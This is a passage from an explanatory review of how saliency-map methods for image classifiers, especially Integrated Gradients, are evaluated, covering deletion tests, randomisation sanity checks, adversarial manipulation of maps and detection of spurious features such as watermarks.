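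|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 37.2 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 44.8 | 69.1 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 60.3 | 80.9 | 62.6 | 82.4 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 64.5 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| IG with SmoothGrad-Squared | 14.9 | 27.8 | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| IG with VarGrad | 16.4 | 25.2 | 55.2 | 73.7 |

In the removal test, Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal, and ordinary SmoothGrad made it even worse. The squared variant of SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues concluded that only some forms of smoothing help, but they could not fully explain why.

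The companion test nearly reverses the order, putting smoothed Integrated Gradients first. A network trained on the 10 percent of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest does almost as well as one trained on the 10 percent it ranks highest. This may be partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed values, so the bottom of the list contains pixels with large negative attributions, which can be just as informative. When they squared the attributions without any smoothing, all the methods did slightly better than random. Ranking signed values therefore explains some of the poor result, but not the large gains from the squared variants.

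### What the retraining test rewards

A retrained network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If the map is good, the test removes the object's pixels, but the position of the hole still shows which side the object was on. The network's accuracy stays high, so the test wrongly rates the map as poor.

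Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on the black-and-white masks that show which pixels a map would remove. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy with masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

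To make the removed pixels harder to spot, Rong and colleagues filled each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, in a test they call ROAD (remove and debias). They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with the three smoothed versions in the table. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels and filled them with a fixed colour, ordinary Integrated Gradients ranked first of the four and SmoothGrad ranked last. With the new filling, SmoothGrad ranked first and ordinary Integrated Gradients second, with the squared variant and VarGrad below them. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings were similar with and without retraining.

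Blurry maps have an advantage in both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the model or the images. The blur can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing one method's map brought its ROAR result level with those of smoother methods.

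This is probably because compact holes destroy more information than scattered ones. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole bird that has been removed. On a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0 percent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2 percent when they formed a single rectangle. They used no knowledge of the model to choose the pixels in either case.

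This could also explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these maps tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. The same bias may have helped SmoothGrad in the ROAD test. ROAR therefore doesn't establish that the squared variants are more faithful, or that ordinary SmoothGrad is worse than guessing.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) argues that established deletion tests on real photographs either use images unlike those the network was trained on or suffer from this kind of leak. It proposes training and testing on images with missing patches whose positions don't depend on the image or its class. The network has then been trained on images with such gaps, and the positions of the gaps give no information about the class.

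### Ratings of smoother maps

Changing the network itself can also produce a cleaner map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network), and adversarial training plus a filter that blurs the signals inside the network. This filter is part of the model that the map explains, whereas SmoothGrad's map describes a blurred version of the model.

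The researchers showed plain gradient maps from all three models to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw maps for 20 images of clothing and everyday objects, without knowing which model each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification.

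| Model | Sufficiency | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 percent chose the smoothed model's map as the most comprehensible. But most of the improvement in the ratings came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 points to sufficiency and only 0.06 to trust.

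The higher trust didn't match accuracy on ordinary images, where the smoothed model made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on both image sets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for the ordinary model. It was much more accurate on altered images, at 53.9 percent compared with 4.8 percent. That was a reason to trust it on such images, but the students couldn't tell from the maps how accurate it was on either kind. The maps' faithfulness, as measured by ROAD, rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.23 on the clothing images.

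The sufficiency rating records whether the students felt they had enough information to understand a decision. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether the students had understood it, for example by asking them to predict what each model would do with a new image. Other researchers have done this with SmoothGrad maps.

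## Does the map reflect what the model has learned?

A saliency map should change when the model changes. A trained network and an untrained one with the same layers give very different predictions. If their maps for the same photograph look alike, the maps can't show what the trained network has learned, however clean they are.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. One replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, and the other compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

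### Random weights

In the weight test, the researchers replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, made a new map for the same image, and compared it with the original. They then randomised the layer below as well, and continued down to the first layer, until nothing the network had learned was left. Randomising one layer at a time, with the others left intact, gave similar results.

They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used two smaller networks, one with convolutional layers and one without, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways:

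- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and -1 for opposite orders. The researchers calculated it both with signed values and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average value, contrast and pattern of small patches at the same position in both maps.
- A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

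The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives maps with sharp outlines. It failed, because these maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. For example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays gave a map for one X-ray that was almost impossible to tell from the map the same network gave with random weights.

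Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the map shows which attributions are positive and which are negative, but does badly if it shows only their size. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps from before and after randomisation also remained similar as measured by SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers had randomised the top layers.

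### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. Shuffled labels contain no information about what the images show, but a large network can memorise them. They trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of its training images, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps for a set of test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

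The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the digit's shape remained. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation, although the network has learned nothing about what makes a 3 a 3.

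### Why the outline remains

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, which has nothing to do with the network. A linear model with three pixels shows the effect:

| Brightness | Trained weight | Random weight | Attribution, trained | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
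| 1 | -2 | 2 | -2 | 2 |

Ranking the pixels by absolute weight gives opposite orders for the two models. Ranking them by absolute attribution gives the same order for both, because the pixels differ more in brightness than in weight. A heatmap of absolute attributions would therefore look much the same for both models. The signed attributions differ, because the brightest pixel counts against the class in one model and for it in the other.

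When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Edges often lie on the object, so someone who expects the classifier to rely on the object may take a map that highlights edges as confirmation.

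Part of the resemblance comes from the design of convolutional networks. The researchers analysed a network that slides a single three-by-three filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In an evenly coloured area, the nine are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient is different. The edge therefore shows up even if the filter's weights are random.

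### Signs, black pixels and the multiplier

Adebayo's group had made an earlier version of this criticism in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that random and trained networks produced similar maps. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly, had already replied to that paper in *A Note about* (2018), where they traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis.

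One was using absolute values, and the other was counting black pixels. About 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns those pixels zero for any network. These shared zeros alone raise the rank correlation between two maps. When Sundararajan and Taly made two lists of random positive numbers and set the same half of the positions to zero in both, the correlation was above 0.8.

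On 50 digits, the signed correlation fell to 0 as the network was randomised. When calculated from absolute values on only the non-black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digits by unrelated random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, so pixel brightness is enough to explain the remaining similarity.

This reply settles what the numbers show, but the problem remains for someone looking at a heatmap, because many heatmaps show absolute values, including the ones the method's inventors published in 2017. Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out that the attributions in the randomised networks summed to nearly zero, because the score for the original label had collapsed. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest pixel hides this drop. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that how attributions are displayed needed more work, and did not argue that their results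 made the method trustworthy.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the multiplier's effect by leaving it out. Without it, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer on, and SSIM was almost half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was close to zero in both versions. However, without the multiplier, the values measure sensitivity and lack completeness. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps made with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of the visible structure comes from the photograph.

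They found no such problem with text. When they used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, its maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The multipliers form no visual pattern that the map could preserve, and their effects tend to cancel out in the sum.

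### Objections to the weight test

The maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike even when the trained network's map is correct. An MNIST picture, for example, contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may well highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of what is visible.

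In one task, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a certain group of classes. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both showed this difference, so both methods passed on these tasks.

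Yona and Greenfeld did not test Integrated Gradients, and they judged the maps by eye. Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it doesn't help the developer with the bone X-ray, who got the same picture from the trained and the random network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains mathematically why the pictures match. The rule for negative values makes the map look more like the input image, even when the weights are random.

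*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further faults in the test. The first is that pure noise does extremely well on it. A program that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would produce two unrelated maps, which the test counts as success. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect shown this when they calibrated their similarity measures, because two maps of Gaussian noise had an average similarity close to 0 on every measure. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so noise may account for part of the plain gradient's good result.

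The second fault is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of empty lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on that patch, so a correct map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a randomised unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, and the signals in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

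Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed little, so its map should have stayed similar.

The weight test's results don't always match those of deletion tests. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the score fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how far their maps change under randomisation, although it doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is more faithful, since deletion tests depend on the replacement and often favour compact regions. The researchers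 recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has any effect.

### Revised tests, 2024 to 2026

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and randomises the network from the bottom up. With less speckle, gradient-based methods lost part of their advantage. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

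The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates the entropy, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The result is

(entropy after full randomisation - entropy before) / entropy before

A random network's output is less certain, so the researchers expect the entropy of a faithful map to rise. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps with entropy close to that of a purely random map. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved the whole highlight from a bird to the sky without changing its values, the measured change would be zero.

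The choice of measure still matters in more recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a network for medical images with a built-in saliency map. After full randomisation, only 10.9 percent of the top tenth of patches were the same in the old and new built-in maps, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically. Integrated Gradients maps changed the most by cosine similarity, with a value of 0.628.

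*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a useful control to tests of Integrated Gradients on a weather model. It compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomised models, and compares each map with the input. If both maps resemble the input, their similarity comes from the data. Integrated Gradients did well in this test, and the results were stable across 50 random predictions and the 50 with the largest errors.

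Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that relevance takes back through the layers, from the output to the pixels. For some methods, these routes differed between the trained and the randomised network even when the heatmaps looked alike. The difference is useful for studying the method, but someone who has only the heatmap can't see it.

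### How to read a pass or a failure

If a map stays the same after full randomisation, a developer shouldn't use it to find out what the network has learned from images of that kind. This applies only when all layers are random, because some similarity is expected if any layers keep their learned weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 1.00 for some maps after randomising only the last three layers of the VGG16 network. The convolutional layers were still intact, so the figure is weak evidence against those maps.

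Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Noise passes them, and so does the plain gradient, even though it suffers from saturation.

The signed values in an Integrated Gradients map depend on what the network has learned, but a visible outline of an object is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise it. A developer can check a map by giving the same network random weights, making a second map of the same image, and drawing it in the same way. Anything that appears in both maps can be explained without the network having learned it.

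### Small changes to the image

The reverse problem is that the map can change while the prediction stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for image changes that a person can't see and that alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Unlike the shifted pixel values described earlier, these changes don't involve adjusting the network.

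Their program changed the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that altered the map most, and never changed any pixel value by more than a fixed limit. They tried three goals: lowering the map's scores for the highest-ranked pixels, moving the map's centre of mass, and shifting the highlights to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

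Researchers tested the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The highest-ranked pixels were unstable even without a deliberate attack. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, less than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would share about 2 percent by chance.

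The random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the instability mostly affected individual pixels and small areas. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. One likely reason is that it averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. At position α on that path, the change to the image is only α times its full size, so the gradients near the baseline are harder to disturb.

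Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their own choosing. They altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched the map of a cat, and in another case until the map spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. Their program minimised

‖h(x + δ) - target map‖² + γ × ‖g(x + δ) - g(x)‖²

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it, h is the map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the program preserves the output. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the predictions from changing.

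This worked for all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 30 steps. They altered 100 photographs per method, and the predicted class never changed. The typical change across all the class probabilities was around 0.001. Completeness does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because it only constrains the sum of the attributions. The image and the baseline each keep almost the same score as before, so the sum also stays almost the same while the attributions move to different pixels.

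### Why the map can move when the score does not

The function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two pixel values. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.99), the first pixel is larger along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of 1 and the second pixel 0. For an input of (0.99, 1), the attributions are 0 and 1. The two images are almost the same and both score 1, but the whole attribution has moved to the other pixel.

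Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. A small step along the surface hardly turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it completely where the surface bends sharply, as it does where x₁ = x₂ in the example. For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature of the surface multiplied by the distance travelled along it. There is no such limit for ReLU networks, because their surfaces have sharp corners. The proof covers only the plain gradient, but the experiments suggest that other methods have the same weakness.

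The number of pixels makes this problem worse. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score that depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose an image has 150,528 values and the weights are all the same size, with squares that add up to 1. Changing one value by 0.01 moves the sum by only about 0.00003, but changing every value by 0.01 in the worst direction moves it by almost 4, which can change the gradients substantially. In this simple model, all the gradients would grow or shrink by the same factor, so the heatmap would look the same. In a network with more layers, the ranking of the gradients can also change.

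The gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and the network behaves differently at each, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. Likewise, the value of the max function depends on a different pixel after the change. But a reader may take the map as an explanation of the prediction for any picture that looks like this one. For example, a doctor might use a map to choose where to take a biopsy, when a slightly different scan would have produced a different map.

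### Does smoothing help?

Since the sharp corners come from the ReLUs, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced them with a rounded version, called softplus, when they computed the maps:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

For large β, softplus is almost the same as a ReLU, and for small β it bends gently. The classifier that makes the predictions keeps its ReLUs. With β around 1, the maps of manipulated images again looked like those of the original images, for all six methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. For a one-layer network, the softplus map provably equals a SmoothGrad map with infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise. The softplus map takes one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad takes one for every noisy copy.

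Smoothing makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map. In tests on 100 images, these attacks matched their target maps less closely than attacks on unsmoothed maps did, even though they changed the images as much or more. The softplus tests included Integrated Gradients, but the SmoothGrad tests covered only the plain gradient and one other method.

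Like any smoothed map, a smoothed Integrated Gradients map is more stable because it describes a blurred version of the model. Suppose we smooth the map of max(x₁, x₂) with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At (1, 0.99) the attributions become about 0.56 and 0.50, and at (0.99, 1) they become about 0.50 and 0.56. The map now barely changes between the two images, but it gives almost half the credit to the smaller pixel, which doesn't affect the score of the actual image. This happens because that pixel is the larger one in many of the noisy copies.

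## Do the maps expose a model that relies on the wrong feature?

A classifier can give the right answers for a bad reason. For example, a Google PAIR classifier learned to recognise cats by a watermark. Researchers call such a feature a spurious signal, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem if the test images contain the same signal, so developers turn to saliency maps.

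Most of the evidence that maps can find faults comes from cases where developers already suspect a particular signal and want to confirm it. It is much harder to find out whether anything is wrong with a model that seems to work.

### Two finds from 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, did find faults they weren't looking for. One was the design flaw in the chemistry network described earlier, which they noticed because differently bonded atoms got the same attribution. The network treated all atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond.

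They found another case in a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the attributions matched rules that people already used, such as "how many" for a number. But in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer. The network's prediction was correct, so a count of its errors would not have revealed this. The paper doesn't report a follow-up test, such as replacing the name and checking whether the score falls.

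These faults were easier to recognise than most faults in an image classifier. Anyone can see that a first name shouldn't determine the type of answer, and chemists know that an atom's neighbours matter. A bright patch on a photograph is harder to interpret, because the network may be using its shape, colour, texture or brightness.

### Watermarks on the cats

In Google PAIR's demonstration with cats and dogs, whether the maps expose a model's reliance on the wrong feature depends heavily on the signal. The maps use the square of the plain gradient, so the demonstration illustrates the problem without testing Integrated Gradients.

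On 50 test images, a network trained on clean photographs and one trained with a watermark on every cat performed about equally well. On new images without watermarks, however, the second network labelled almost every animal a dog.

The researchers took the highest 0.5 percent of values in each map and counted how many lay in a rectangle around the watermark. For the network trained with a watermark on every cat, most of these values lay inside the rectangle. When this network mistook a watermarked dog for a cat, the map highlighted the corner with the watermark. The maps highlighted that corner less clearly for cats without a watermark, and a few did not highlight it at all, although the network had misclassified these cats.

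The maps did worse when only half of the training cats had watermarks. For watermarked dogs that the network mistook for cats, the maps still had most of their highlights in the rectangle. But the network also mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, and very few of the maps for those cats highlighted the corner. Google PAIR points out that some of these maps may be correct. A network that learned both watermarks and animals may get an unmarked cat wrong because it learned the animals badly.

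Another network relied on the animal's colour, and its maps highlighted the face and body, the regions a person would want highlighted. A map shows where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels matters. If a network labelled every orange animal a cat, its maps would still highlight the animal, because that is where the orange pixels are. A pixel's separate attributions for red, green and blue might hint at a reliance on colour, but most heatmaps combine the three into one number per pixel.

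### When the signal is missing

A simple function shows why a missing watermark is hard to see on a map. Let m be the brightness of the corner, from 0 for black to 1 for a white watermark, and let the score for "cat" be

F(m) = 0.1 + 0.8 × ReLU(2m - 1)

A cat with a watermark scores 0.9. A cat with a black corner scores 0.1, and the network labels it a dog only because the watermark is missing. The gradient is 0 at m = 0 because the ReLU is inactive there. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives the corner 0, because the corner matches the baseline.

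Using the same photograph with the watermark added as the baseline would reveal the model's reliance on the mark. The corner would then get an attribution of -0.8, which is exactly how much lower the cat photograph's score is without the mark. But only someone who already suspected the watermark would choose this baseline.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training images. It often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes could not show the patch, because the patch wasn't in the picture. The researchers instead found the training images that had influenced the prediction and made maps of those, which did show the patch.

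### Planting a fault on purpose

Researchers can't be certain which features a network relies on when it is trained on ordinary data, so they add known signals to the training images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

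The researchers used SSIM, as in the randomisation tests, to compare each map with an ideal one that credited only the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the highest of the 15 methods, while a map of random noise scored almost 0. Integrated Gradients scored 0.85 against a second version of the ideal map, which was adjusted to how each method rated a background without an animal. The researchers concluded that maps can identify a spurious background.

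Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the ideal map may be wrong. They trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. A network that can use the background doesn't necessarily ignore the animal, so a map that assigns some importance to the animal could be correct.

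Their own test removes this ambiguity. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They altered every image that had one of the two labels, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of it, or changing its brightness or hue. Without using the alteration, no network can reliably exceed 50 percent accuracy on new images. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 had an accuracy above 95 percent, so those 70 must have relied on the alteration almost entirely.

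A good map should therefore put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region. Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one image) and SHAP, but not Integrated Gradients. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its attribution inside the region. An evenly spread map would have averaged 40 percent, because the regions covered 40 percent of the image on average.

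They also saved the networks at several stages of training. In this setup, a network must be relying more on the alteration as its accuracy rises, so the share of attribution in that region should rise too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Maps also tended to show a watermark better when it was present than when its absence determined the answer. SHAP was better at finding large watermarks than small ones, which a developer is more likely to overlook.

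### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

These tests measure whether a map marks a signal that the researchers added to the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also considered a developer who doesn't know what to look for. Their three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task, they linked one class with one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

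To verify that the networks relied on these signals, they added each signal to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the linked class. They then counted how many images switched to that class. If 90 out of 100 switched, the network's spurious score was 0.90. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1.

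They then compared maps in three ways, again using SSIM:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. If they are very similar, the maps give a developer no reason to suspect the spurious network.
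- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. If they are very similar, the map of a normal network may also seem to show a fault.

The researchers treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that is usually black:

| Images | Signal | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
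|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | Tag | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Hand X-rays | Blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Knee X-rays | Blur | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well on two of the three tasks but hardly marked the blur. The blur result for hand X-rays is less certain, because one table in the paper gives 0.19 and another, which seems to report the same comparison, gives 0.49. That second table also gives 0.62 for the tag and 0.59 for the stripes.

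False alarms are a serious problem even for the tag. The researchers compared both networks' maps with the ideal map for the spurious network. On dog photographs, the normal network scored 0.77 and the spurious one 0.79, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could hardly tell which network relied on it. The difference was larger on hand X-rays, at 0.46 and 0.67.

Integrated Gradients multiplies by brightness, which may explain part of this. It doesn't explain all of it, because the plain gradient, which skips that step, had the same problem on the dogs, with 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the spurious one.

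The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps could not reliably reveal an unknown signal. But values of 0.24 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. The fault may not have caused this difference, since two normal networks with different random starting weights could also produce different maps. A developer also usually has only one trained network and no normal one to compare it with.

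### Can people spot the fault?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other.

Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a SmoothGrad map of the plain gradient, so the study did not test Integrated Gradients on people. Another, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "tag" or "floppy ears". The third showed the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings:

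| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when they were given a warning. The SmoothGrad maps may have made people more cautious, as the median rating for the spurious model was 3 with the maps and 4 without them. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning did not change the median. A tester who gives that rating might investigate further or might approve the model.

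Adebayo and colleagues did show people Integrated Gradients maps in the 2020 study. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate models on the same kind of scale. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the normal model and the one that relied on backgrounds. With the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, it was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds.

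Most of the participants who rated the spurious model said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model. They rejected models with other faults, such as one trained on wrong labels, much more firmly, relying mainly on the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be because people can check a dog's breed for themselves. A tester who can't read an X-ray couldn't check a model's diagnosis in the same way.

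The study divided only 54 participants among several methods, so it is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is worse than the plain gradient for this purpose. It does show that people can fail to reach the right decision even when a map marks the spurious background, as these maps did in the tests with the ideal map.

### Information that people can't see

Maps may contain more evidence of a fault than people can see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which takes a map as input and predicts whether the network that produced it relies on a spurious signal. The paper used Integrated Gradients maps for images of simple computer-generated shapes, and the signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image.

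For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the second classifier on the maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps from the other 30 of each. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Flat shapes (dSprites), all images | Flat shapes, no signal, other classes | 3D scenes (3dshapes), all images | 3D scenes, no signal, other classes |
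|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
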